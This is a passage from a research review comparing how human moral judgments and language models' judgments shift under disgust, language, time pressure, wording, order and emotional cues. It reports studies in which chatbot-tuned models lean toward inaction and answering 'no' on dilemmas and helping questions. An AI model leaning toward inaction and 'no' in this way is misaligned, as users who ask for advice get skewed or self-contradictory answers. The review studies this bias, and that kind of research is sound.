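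The original experiment had also suggested that political conservatives were especially susceptible, although it included only 19 of them. Among 142 conservatives in the replications, average ratings were slightly lower after the bitter drink than after the sweet one.

Landy and Goodwin's meta-analysis shows that these failures are not isolated. Across 50 experiments, disgust made judgments harsher by an average of only 0.11. Published experiments averaged 0.17 and unpublished ones 0.03. Trim-and-fill, the correction for missing studies that shrank the average wording effect, lowered the published estimate to −0.01, close to the unpublished average.

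Even 0.11 may be too high. Someone who watches the *Trainspotting* scene may disapprove of the man in it, and someone at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter. Either feeling could affect the next judgment even without disgust. Landy and Goodwin calculate that a simple experiment would need about 2,600 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.11, whereas most of the original experiments had fewer than 150.

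Tastes and smells seemed to be an exception, with an average effect of 0.37, but this figure depends heavily on the first fart-spray and bitter-drink experiments. The other four overall results for moral judgments in that group ranged from −0.18 to 0.11. Landy and Goodwin also wrote before the large replication of the bitter-drink experiment.

A more recent meta-analysis, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), seems to contradict Landy and Goodwin's. It put the average effect of disgust on moral judgment at 0.40 across 101 studies, but 49 of those studies were correlational. Many of these found that people who are easily disgusted also make harsher moral judgments. That could be true even if a passing smell never changed anyone's mind, because people with strict standards may notice more dirt and bad manners and so feel disgust more often.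 The meta-analysis also included only peer-reviewed work, which leaves out unpublished experiments, where Landy and Goodwin found almost no effect.

Small positive studies continue to appear, but they disagree about which judgments are affected. Some earlier experiments found that disgust affects only judgments about "purity", such as those about taboo sex or food. *Scents of right and wrong* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in 36 students. They judged cruelty, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more harshly when exposed to a fishy smell than to a strawberry scent, but they did not judge purity violations more harshly. If disgust really affected one kind of judgment, we would expect the experiments to agree on which kind. Landy and Goodwin found almost identical average effects, 0.10 for purity and 0.11 for everything else.

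Researchers have studied other unpleasant feelings less than disgust. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people put a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water while they judged offences. Those with a hand in ice water judged most harshly. Physical discomfort may therefore matter more than disgust, but a single experiment is weak evidence in a field where many results have failed to replicate.

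### Judging in a foreign language

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) reported in *Your Morals Depend on Language* that people were substantially more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they used a foreign language, even though translating a dilemma doesn't change what happens in it.

Later work has found this effect to be smaller. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a meta-analysis that found a reliable effect for dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim, such as pushing someone off a footbridge, but not for dilemmas like the one with the lever. Even for the footbridge kind, the effect was below the usual threshold for a small one. If that threshold is a *d* of 0.2, the difference would be less than the gap between 46% and 54% of people approving.

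Costa and colleagues thought that a foreign language stirs less emotion, which makes pushing someone to their death seem less repellent. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) tested this explanation in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*. People felt less emotion in the foreign language in both the lever and footbridge dilemmas, but only their footbridge verdicts changed, and the drop in emotion did not statistically account for that change. In further stories, the language mattered when the proposed act broke a social or moral norm. Geipel and colleagues suggest that norms come to mind less readily in a foreign language.

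People may also judge dilemmas differently in a foreign language because they don't fully understand what they read. In *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023) studied Russian speakers who read dilemmas in English, and concluded that proficiency and comprehension matter for the effect. This affects whether we should call the effect brittleness, because someone who gives a different verdict after misreading a dilemma has not changed their mind about the same case.

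Poor understanding could also lead some people to guess. Suppose 20% of people approve of pushing when they read the dilemma in their own language. If one in ten guesses at random when reading it in a foreign language, about 23% will approve, a *d* of roughly 0.1. So a little guessing could produce an effect as small as the one in the meta-analysis, even if nobody's moral outlook changed. Guessing should also make people slightly less willing to pull the lever, since most approve of that. Geipel and colleagues found no such drop, but one of about three percentage points would be easy to miss.

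Kirova and colleagues used a method that can help separate these explanations. Along with the usual dilemmas, experimenters include some in which acting would cause more harm than it prevents, so both a dislike of harming people and a concern for the best outcome count against acting. If people approve of acting in these cases more often when using a foreign language, guessing or misreading becomes a more likely explanation.

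### Time pressure and mental load

According to Joshua Greene's dual-process model, quick and effortless thinking makes people refuse to harm one person to save several, while slower thinking makes them more willing to do it. People under time pressure should therefore refuse more often.

Rehren's *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (2024) combined 68 studies of this prediction, with 14,003 participants in total. In every study, people made judgments about dilemmas in which harming someone would prevent greater harm. Some studies set a deadline or made people wait before answering. Some gave people a second task, such as remembering a pattern of dots. Others made people tired or stressed beforehand, for instance by keeping them awake, or encouraged them to think carefully or rely on intuition.

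The average effect was 0.06 in the predicted direction, which was not statistically significant. With a correction for missing studies, it was −0.02. Deadlines and delays had no reliable effect on their own, and neither did mental load or exhaustion. Footbridge dilemmas, which are supposed to suit the theory best, averaged only 0.03. Some groups of studies did fit the theory. Studies with student samples and studies with European samples each averaged 0.15, and studies that confirmed their method had worked, for example by checking that people with a deadline answered faster, averaged 0.11. But Rehren knew of no version of the theory that predicts a difference for students or Europeans, and did not correct any of these figures for publication bias.

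On average, hurried people do not judge these dilemmas noticeably differently. In one of the largest experiments, reported in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), people under time pressure chose to sacrifice one person for the greater good in 48.6% of the dilemmas, compared with 45.3% for people who had to wait. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted.

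Mental load can slow people's moral judgments, however. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) describes a well-known experiment in which people read dilemmas while watching a stream of digits and pressing a key at every 5. The extra task made them take longer to approve of sacrifices like pushing the man off the bridge. This delay is a sign of brittleness only if their verdicts changed too.

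Time pressure could change individual answers even if the average stays the same. If hurry made some people more willing to sacrifice someone and others less willing, the two changes would cancel out. Careless answers could also go unnoticed, because when opinion on a dilemma is evenly split, people who guess will split evenly too. To detect such changes, experimenters would have to give people the same dilemmas twice and compare how often they changed their answers with and without a deadline.

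Time pressure is the closest moral counterpart to the brief exposures used with adversarial images, but the experiments measured different things. The image experiments tested whether altered pictures misled hurried viewers more than control pictures did. Rehren measured whether hurry and the other manipulations changed people's verdicts, not whether they made people easier to sway. A true counterpart would be to present a dilemma in two wordings, both with and without a deadline, and check whether the wording affected hurried people more. In the experiment with philosophers and other academics, which came close to this test, wording and order swayed people just as much when they had to wait and reflect.

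### Choosing cues for a human baseline

The best-supported cues for a human baseline are changes in how a case is presented, especially describing the outcomes of disease-type problems as people who are "saved" or people who "die", and changing the order of trolley cases. Both had clear effects in a large experiment. Experimenters can also use a foreign language for dilemmas like the footbridge, if they check comprehension and expect a very small effect.

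Disgust, cleanliness, time pressure and mental load should not count as examples of human brittleness. A deadline could still be useful for testing whether hurrying makes people more sensitive to wording.

Using the original effect sizes would greatly exaggerate how brittle people's moral judgments are. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier for wording effects, the first bitter-drink result (*d* = 1.09) is equivalent to the share of people condemning an act rising from 29% to 71%. The replications put the effect below 0.30, which is equivalent to a rise smaller than 44% to 56%, and possibly no rise at all. If a language model judged acts much more harshly whenever a prompt mentioned a bad taste, the 2011 experiment would be no reason to think that people do the same.

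## How many judgments a frame changes, and when a change is an error

Wording and order shift moral judgments more reliably than smells and moods do. But a shift in a group's average does not show how many people would change their judgments, or whether the change would be a mistake. Both questions matter in philosophers' long-running dispute over whether framing effects give us reason to distrust our moral intuitions.

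### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

In 2008 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used framing effects to attack moral intuitionism, the view that we can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. In this debate, a moral intuition is a moral belief that someone holds without inferring it, such as an immediate conviction that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge. In outline, the argument that Demaree-Cotton examines runs as follows:

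1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and we ought to know this, then we need support from inference to be justified in holding them.
2. If framing affects moral intuitions in some circumstances, they are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that it does.
5. So in those circumstances we need support from inference to be justified in holding our moral intuitions.

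The first premise resembles ordinary advice about eyesight. Someone who knows they misjudge colours under street lamps should look again in daylight before insisting that a car was blue. The third premise rests on experiments like the ones on trolley cases, and the fourth rests on the fact that anyone can read about them.

The second premise depends on consistency. Suppose someone reads that diverting the trolley will kill one person and judges that diverting it is wrong. They are then committed to its being wrong however the story is worded, just as they would be whatever accent they heard it in. If they would have judged it not wrong after reading that it saves five, one of the two verdicts must be mistaken, even if we do not know which. This is useful because people do not agree on a list of moral truths for checking the answers, just as they may not agree on the true label for an altered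 picture.

The conclusion is about justification. It allows that people might still support their moral beliefs with arguments, and it does not imply that they lack the concept of wrongness. It requires that they have the concept, because a verdict can be mistaken about wrongness only if it is about wrongness. Likewise, the person under the street lamp may be wrong about the car's color and still know what blue is.

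### How often a frame settles the verdict

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise but rejects the second. Few philosophers think that a belief must come from a perfectly reliable process to be justified, since eyesight would fail that test too. Framing effects therefore threaten justification only if a frame is likely enough to *determine* someone's verdict, meaning that the person would have given an inconsistent verdict if the frame alone had been different. Sinnott-Armstrong did not set an exact limit, but gave 45% as an example of a chance of error that is too high.

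Demaree-Cotton estimated the chance that framing changes a judgment by subtracting one group's result from the other's. In Haidt and Baron's car story, 88% of people thought it worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger when the stranger came first, and 66% did when the friend came first. Demaree-Cotton inferred that 22% of these verdicts depended on order and 78% would have stayed the same.

The same subtraction for 30 framing effects from several studies showed that 80% of judgments stayed the same on average, ranging from 60% to 96%. The average leaves out comparisons that showed no significant effect. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% is probably enough for a belief to be justified, at least initially, but has no very firm intuition about where the limit lies.

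Everyday moral judgments may be steadier than these figures suggest. Research on other kinds of framing indicates that it affects people less when they hold strong attitudes or are personally involved, and most of the moral experiments used strange dilemmas with no obvious answer. For example, the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau is confident that no change of wording would alter his belief that it is wrong to torture a child for the sake of it. Few people would doubt that, but the experiments had not explored the many cases that are less clear than torture and more familiar than trolley dilemmas.

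Outside the laboratory, however, several frames may act on the same judgment. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of changing a verdict, only about half of verdicts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51) would be unchanged by all three. Demaree-Cotton also raised this worry, and knew of no experiments on how frames combine.

### What a difference between groups leaves open

McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object that the difference between two groups' verdicts is not the chance that a frame determines a randomly chosen person's verdict. They are right, and the two can differ greatly.

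In the car experiment, each person saw the stories in only one order. We can still imagine sorting everyone by what they would have said in each order. The results do not tell us how many people belong in each row of this table, because both columns of numbers fit them equally well:

| Would rate the lie to a friend as worse | Fewest switches | Most switches |
|---|---|---|
| In both orders | 66% | 54% |
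| Only with the stranger first | 22% | 34% |
| Only with the friend first | 0% | 12% |
| In neither order | 12% | 0% |
| **Total who would switch** | **22%** | **46%** |

In each column, the first two rows add up to 88%, and the first and third add up to 66%. To see why no other arrangement gives a total outside this range, let *b* be the percentage who would rate the lie to a friend as worse in both orders. The percentage who would switch is then

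(88 − *b*) + (66 − *b*) = 154 − 2*b*.

The value of *b* is at most 66, because only 66% gave this verdict with the friend first. It is at least 54, because 88 and 66 add up to 54 more than 100, so the two groups must overlap by at least that much. The percentage who would switch is therefore between 22 and 46.

The range is wider for Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, where 72% chose the sure program in one version and 22% in the other. Here *b* can be anything from 0 to 22, since the two groups need not overlap. The percentage who would switch is 94 − 2*b*, which is between 50 and 94. These ranges treat the percentages as exact, so sampling error adds further uncertainty.

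Subtraction therefore gives only the minimum share of people who would switch. Across all 30 effects in Demaree-Cotton's review, the same calculation gives an average of between 20% and 69% who would switch. The share who would keep the same judgment is therefore 80% at best, and could be as low as 31%.

That figure would be right if nobody moved in the opposite direction to the group as a whole. Demaree-Cotton makes this assumption in a passage on the mathematics. It is often plausible, since being told that an action saves five people is unlikely to make many readers less willing to take it.

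But another experiment in the review shows that a change of wording can move people in opposite directions. Participants read that either "Jim" or "you" could save a group of captives by shooting one of them, and said whether that person was morally obligated to do it. Among people who were not philosophers, 53% said that Jim was obligated and 19% said that "you" were. Among philosophers, the figures were 9% for Jim and 36% for "you". In a group made up equally of philosophers and others, the overall figures would be 31% and 27.5%. The change of wording must have affected at least three in ten people in that group, but subtracting one overall figure from the other would give only about one in thirty.

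For the same reason, a study that finds no difference between groups does not show that a frame has no effect on individuals. In the experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, 46% of people accepted pushing the man off the footbridge in one order and 48% did in the other. Those figures are compatible with anywhere from 2% to 94% of people changing their judgment with the order, though the high end is implausible without a reason to expect so much switching in both directions.

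### From switching to error

Even an exact switching rate would give only a minimum error rate. Suppose a moral claim is either true or false, two ways of presenting it are equivalent, and people meet each equally often. Anyone who switches is right under one frame and wrong under the other, so they are wrong half the time. The overall error rate is therefore at least half the share of people who switch.

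If 20% of people switch their verdict when the frame changes, at least 10% of verdicts are wrong. If 69% switch, which is the highest average compatible with the studies in Demaree-Cotton's review, at least 35% are wrong. Switching would guarantee an error rate of 45%, Sinnott-Armstrong's example of too much, only if 90% of people switched. The top of the range for the disease problem is above 90%, but its participants said which program they favored, so it is less clear that either answer was an error. On these figures, framing alone doesn't establish that moral intuitions in general are as unreliable as in Sinnott-Armstrong's example.

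The rate of switching does not show that people's verdicts are reliable either. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, warns against confusing reliability with consistency, since people can give the same wrong answer every time. If 20% of people switch between two frames, and the right answer is the same in both, the switchers are wrong half the time. The overall error rate could then be anywhere from 10%, if everyone else is always right, to 90%, if everyone else is always wrong. With no switching, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

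The acceptable rate of error also depends on what is at stake. McDonald and colleagues point out that an error rate that does little harm in a hypothetical case may be unacceptable when moral mistakes can break up families and friendships. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) made a similar reply to Joshua May in an earlier commentary, *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* May had argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and only in small ways. They dispute his estimates, but also argue that framing would cause trouble even if the estimates were correct.

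Andow gives another reason why rare switching might not be reassuring. Framing can change how strongly someone holds a verdict without changing the verdict. Two people might both think that it is wrong to claim benefits without being entitled to them, and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. If one feels strongly only about the first point and the other only about the second, they will probably design very different welfare systems. A frame that weakened only one of these convictions could therefore change someone's overall position on welfare, even if their yes-or-no answers on both points stayed the same.

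Average ratings alone don't show how many people's verdicts depend on the order of the cases. Andow calculated large order effects on people's ratings in the trolley experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, with Cohen's *d* between 0.74 and 0.95. In the trapdoor case, average agreement with dropping a stranger onto the track was 3.24 out of 6 in one order and 2.12 in the other. Some of this difference comes from people who would have given the opposite verdict in the other order, because the share who disagreed also rose, from 52% to 80%. The averages by themselves suggest only a change of strength, since both are on the disagreeing side of the scale.

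Andow suggests that philosophers could avoid the problem by attending to which way an intuition points and ignoring how strong it is. Andow admits that this would be difficult in practice, because people may weigh their intuitions without noticing. It would also give up something valuable, since the strength of a conviction is often all someone has to go on when two of their intuitions conflict.

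### Asking the same people twice

To find out how many people change their judgment when the framing changes, experimenters have to show both versions to the same people. McDonald and colleagues found only 19 articles that did this with good and bad descriptions of an outcome, and 86 that showed each version to different people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of moral framing on the same people in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021). They concluded that their results strengthen the evidence against the reliability of some of our moral judgments. This is narrower than the claim that moral intuitions in general are unreliable.

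If such experiments present the two versions close together, people may notice the connection and try to be consistent, which hides switching that would have occurred if they had seen each version separately. The philosophers and other academics tested by Schwitzgebel and Cushman may have done this when they answered two similar disaster problems in a row. Leaving a week between the versions makes people less likely to remember their first answer, but some will answer differently a week later even if the case is the same.

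We therefore need to know how often people change their verdicts when the case stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured this with six dilemmas in which someone could cause one person's death to save others. The 288 participants in the final sample rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. The experimenters changed the characters' names between sessions to make the stories harder to recognise.

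About half of the ratings (49%) changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale ("neither"), switching between "should" and "should not". Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. The ratings that crossed it moved by 3.6 points on average, so most of these people made more than a small shift around the midpoint. Reversals were least common (8%) for a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient for their organs and most common (20%) for diverting poisonous gas from five workers to one. The footbridge dilemma had 10%.

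Changing one's mind for a good reason is not an error, but most of the reversals do not seem to have happened that way. When 241 participants rated the dilemmas a third time, 12% of the ratings crossed the middle of the scale again. People who had changed their answer once were more likely to change it a second time, whereas someone persuaded by an argument would normally keep the new verdict. About 16% of people said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, but they accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals.

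Some of the changes may be careless answers rather than real changes of mind. The experimenters excluded people who failed an attention check but accept that they can't rule out measurement error. They also considered whether judgments about dilemmas are unusually unstable because dilemmas are designed to be hard. Rehren (2020) had predicted this in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, but found that these judgments were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality.

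The repeated dilemmas also help with a question Demaree-Cotton left open. If a fifth of verdicts depend on a frame, everyone could be vulnerable a fifth of the time, or a fifth of people could be vulnerable all the time. Reversals without a change of frame look more like the first possibility. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, about 40% of people would reverse on none of the six and 4% on three or more. The actual figures were 46% and about 5%. Framing could still work differently, for example if some people pay closer attention to wording than others.

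The 14% figure is a rough baseline for reversals in experiments that test the same people a week apart. If 30% of people reversed their verdicts after a week and a change of wording, about 14% would probably have reversed anyway, and the wording would account for the remaining 16 percentage points. An experiment with different cases or a different scale would need its own control group that sees the same version twice. Without one, we can't fairly say that people or language models switched because of a frame.

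Random wavering doesn't explain the differences between groups in the earlier experiments. If 7% of people switch from "should" to "should not" and another 7% switch the other way, the group's totals stay the same, so wavering mostly cancels out in group comparisons. The differences of about 20 points in Demaree-Cotton's review are therefore effects of framing beyond this wavering. Testing the same people a week apart will usually show more switching than a comparison of groups would suggest, because it counts changes in both directions.

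### When two versions are equivalent

Switching judgments between two versions of a case is a sign of error only if the versions are the same in every way that matters morally. Whether they are is partly a moral question, and people disagree about it.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is an error to judge "you" and a named stranger differently. In an experiment by Nadelhoffer and Feltz, 90% of people said that "John" may divert the trolley, but only 65% said that "you" may. Sinnott-Armstrong considers the person's identity morally irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton doubts this because people know much more about themselves than about John. They may know what their motives would be, whether they could carry out the act, and how they would live with it afterwards, all of which could bear on whether they should do it.

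This explains how the two versions could differ in relevant ways, but not why philosophers and other people moved in opposite directions in the story about the captives. Perhaps they drew different conclusions about themselves, or perhaps the word "you" affected them in a way unrelated to reasons. The dispute makes little difference to the overall estimate, because leaving out all four results that involve "you" raises Demaree-Cotton's average only from 80% to 81%.

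The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that two descriptions with the same literal content may still not be equivalent, because speakers don't choose between them at random and the choice can *leak* information. People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that someone has been drinking from it. Similarly, a surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive may be hinting that this is a good result.

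The disease problem is open to a related objection. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. The gamble saves 200 people on average, so on this reading the sure program looks better than the gamble in the first version and worse in the second. Someone who only wanted to save as many lives as possible would then choose the sure program in the first version and the gamble in the second, which is the pattern Tversky and Kahneman found.

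This reading can't explain every framing effect. In Horvath and Wiegmann's shark story, neither ending told people anything new about the outcome. The ending might still have suggested what the writer thought of the act, but a verdict on whether to let five people die is not very secure if a hint about a stranger's opinion can change it. McDonald and colleagues accept that critics can raise this kind of objection, but say that critics have to argue it case by case, and that truly equivalent frames would still reveal unreliability.

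When the order of cases changes someone's judgment, the change isn't necessarily an error, even though order doesn't alter the facts of a case. Someone who judges the lever case after the footbridge case has had more to think about than someone who judges it first. Thinking about the push may have reminded them of a reason not to kill, and responding to a reason is not an error. A fairer test would let people revise all their answers after seeing both cases. If people who saw the cases in different orders still disagreed, it would be hard to attribute the difference to what they had learned.

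The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that some framing effects can be rational even when a person knows that two descriptions refer to the same act. In Greek legend, Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis so that his fleet can sail. He might prefer obeying Artemis to failing his fleet, and failing his fleet to murdering his daughter, although he knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks these preferences can be rational because each description draws attention to something that really matters about the act.

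The defence works best for people who have both descriptions in mind, but most participants in framing experiments saw only one. Showing them the other would help distinguish two kinds of switching. Some people might remain torn between the two descriptions, in which case their different answers reflected a real conflict between reasons. Others might say the wording had misled them and withdraw one answer, which would make that answer an error by their own standards.

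This is about as close as a framing experiment can come to identifying a moral mistake without assuming an answer to the moral question. Such an experiment can't detect a mistake that people make under every description. For example, a slaveholder who thought slavery was permissible however it was described would have shown no framing effect.

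## Language models given the same moral perturbations

Experimenters can give language models the same moral stories, rewordings and rating scales that they give people. Few studies do this and also check how often people and models answer differently when the same question is repeated unchanged. Some of the largest studies had no human participants.

Early models' moral judgments looked fairly human. *A moral Turing test* reports that two versions of GPT-3.5, like people, accepted a sacrifice more readily when the harm was impersonal, as with the trolley lever. Later experiments changed the question or how the story was told, and found clearer differences between models and people.

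### Inaction and the word "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) comes closest to running the human experiments on models. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the design. In the first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) answered 22 questions. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

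The models chose inaction in the moral dilemmas more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that inaction also affected the models' answers to questions about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. Models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time on average when it only required carrying on as before, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people.

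A preference for inaction is not in itself brittle, because a model could consistently apply the common view that causing harm is worse than allowing it. The models' tendency to answer "no" is harder to defend. Suppose your roommate needs help while you are on an important call. A model might answer "no" when you ask whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when you ask whether to stay on the call instead of helping, even though the two answers recommend opposite actions.

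A preregistered second study reworded the dilemmas to separate the tendency to answer "no" from the preference for inaction. It had 474 participants in the published version and 490 in the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. Models, unlike people, tended to answer "no" even when the physical action stayed the same, although the preprint reports GPT-4o as an exception.

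A third study used everyday dilemmas based on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The experimenters worded the question in two ways, asking about doing something and about not doing it. 404 Media reports an average gap of 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings for people, and gaps of 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. People's bias was small, and even the least affected model's was about twice as large. For the most affected model, at least a third of the answers must have depended on the wording.

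To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had learned only to predict text, one was trained further as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, was trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version strongly favoured inaction and "no". Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model toward what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. This is the most likely explanation because all three versions share the same origin. However, results from one family of models can't show that chatbot training generally has this effect.

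The leaning toward "no" also appears outside moral questions. Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for this tendency and instead found a bias toward "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. In English, offering "yes" and "no" instead of the neutral options A and B increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%.

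### What the bias consists of in newer models

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten newer models on 20 dilemmas, nearly all with the same story texts that Cheung and colleagues had used. The models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and some ran at several levels of reasoning, totaling 1.35 million trials. The experiment measured how yes-no bias varies between models, but Huang did not recruit a new group of people to compare them with.

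A model may answer "no" because it rejects the action, because of the word itself, or because "no" comes last in "yes or no". To separate these, Huang asked both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?". Let *p*₊ be the share of answers that endorse an action when "yes" endorses it, and *p*₋ the share that endorse it when "no" does. The bias is

*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋

If a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" 30% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 80% of the time, *b* is −0.5, a strong bias toward "no".

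Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had the largest bias, −0.91, when the prompt offered "yes or no". With "no or yes", its bias was about −0.49. The average of the two (−0.70) measures the bias toward the word "no", and half the difference (−0.21) measures the bias toward whichever word came last. Huang then had the models answer with neutral letters, where "A" meant yes in some prompts and no in others. Sonnet 4.5 then showed no reliable tendency to reject what the question proposed, so its earlier bias came from the word "no" and the order of the options.

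GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost the opposite pattern. With reasoning switched off, its bias on ordinary yes-or-no questions was only −0.08, but with neutral letters it leaned toward the affirmative answer by 0.42, so it tended to say both that it approved of an action and that it opposed it. But when Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with two full questions about opposite actions, in the style of the original study, the leaning fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

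Sonnet 5 leaned slightly toward "yes", so not all newer models are biased toward "no". Every model had some measurable bias, although Opus 5's biases were small at its highest level of reasoning. Reasoning reduced the overall bias by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5 and 0.28 in Opus 5. In Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the bias toward the last option but not the bias toward a particular word.

Wording made the most difference on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided. Huang describes this with the formula

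*p*± = σ((θ ± *m*) / *s*)

Here θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, from −1 to +1, *m* is how far the wording pushes it, and *s* is how gradually the answer changes as the stance changes. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.1. On an evenly balanced dilemma (θ = 0), changing the wording moves endorsement from 27% to 73%. When θ is 0.8, the same change moves endorsement by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though the model is just as susceptible.

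A model that rarely changes its answer may therefore be robust, or it may have faced few dilemmas it found close. Gemini 3 Flash had a small average bias, but only three dilemmas were near its point of indecision, and the formula indicated two larger biases that partly cancelled out. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was near indecision on 17 of 18 dilemmas, yet whether the answer word was "yes" or "no" hardly affected it. Comparisons between people and models have the same problem, because a dilemma that divides people may be easy for a model.

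The models' stances were much steadier than their yes-or-no answers. When Huang asked the models for a decision in their own words and had other models classify the replies, 97.5% of the replies committed to one of the two actions. These decisions agreed well with the stances the same models gave on rating scales (median correlation 0.87).

### Contexts that sway people too

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) compared 22 models with 132 people. The study started with dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages, and changed each dilemma in up to three ways. One version spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule. Another described the victims' suffering vividly, with phrases such as "terrified screams". A third replaced strangers with people close to the reader, such as family. The human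 survey covered 20 scenarios, and each person saw only one version of each scenario.

All three changes made people more willing to break the rule. The increase was 8.3 percentage points for explicit benefits, 10.5 for vivid suffering and 12.2 for closer relationships. Nearly all the models also became more willing, mostly by 5 to 15 points. But explicit benefits had the largest average effect on the models and closer relationships the smallest, the reverse of the order in people.

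Models and people can shift by similar amounts on average but differ on particular scenarios. Sauter and Schirmer took the models from each provider that were closest to people, six in total, and correlated the size of each model's shift in each scenario with the size of the human shift. The 18 correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.61. Only three reached about 0.45, the level at which chance becomes an unlikely explanation with 20 scenarios.

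Noise in the human figures may partly explain the models' scores. If the 132 people were split evenly, about 33 saw each version of a scenario. With groups that small, chance alone would typically change the result for an evenly balanced scenario by about 12 points, as much as the average effect, so even a model that tracked people's true reactions perfectly would get a mediocre score.

A model that agreed with people on the original scenarios did not necessarily shift its verdicts as people did when the scenarios were changed. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B had the lowest agreement of the six models on the original scenarios, at 35%, but its shifts tracked people's best for the changes involving explicit benefits and vivid suffering.

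It is unclear whether these shifts show brittleness in either people or models. Many people think they owe more to family than to strangers, so swapping one for the other changes something that matters. A shift caused by spelling out a benefit the reader could already infer is closer to a pure framing effect.

### The narrator's feelings

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotions to 4,678 short situations from the same Reddit forum. For example, they put "Feeling relief" or "Feeling sadness" in front of a parent's statement about cutting a teenage daughter off from the internet. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

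The added emotions had the largest effect on Qwen-3-8B, a small model. Positive emotions raised its ratings by 1.21 points on average, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. For GPT-5.1, the changes were +0.12 and −0.24, and for Gemini 3 Flash they were −0.12 and −0.17. Some emotions had the opposite effect to most others of their kind. Remorse, though negative, made an act seem more acceptable, and relief, though positive, made it seem less so.

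The paper's headline figure, that emotion can reverse up to 20% of moral judgments, comes from a different test. This test used groups of four claims about what someone is justified in expecting, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. The experimenters added the same emotion to all four claims and checked whether the unreasonable ones received higher ratings than the reasonable ones. With negative emotions, this happened in 20% of the groups for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 3% for GPT-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

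The human comparison is too small to support firm conclusions. Four people rated 100 of the Reddit situations, and nobody took the test with groups of claims. On average, positive emotions raised their ratings by 0.20 and negative ones by 0.25. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the models' systematic shifts. But one of the four showed the models' usual pattern, and another rated acts 0.85 points higher when the narrator had a negative emotion. The average human shifts were about as large as GPT-5.1's, so judging by size, people seem less susceptible than the most susceptible small models, but not less susceptible than models in general.

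The experiment also differs from the human studies with foul smells and bitter drinks, which changed the state of the person judging. Here the emotion belongs to the person whose act is being judged. Remorse can be a good reason for a milder verdict, so some of the shifts may be appropriate.

### Retelling the story and changing the question

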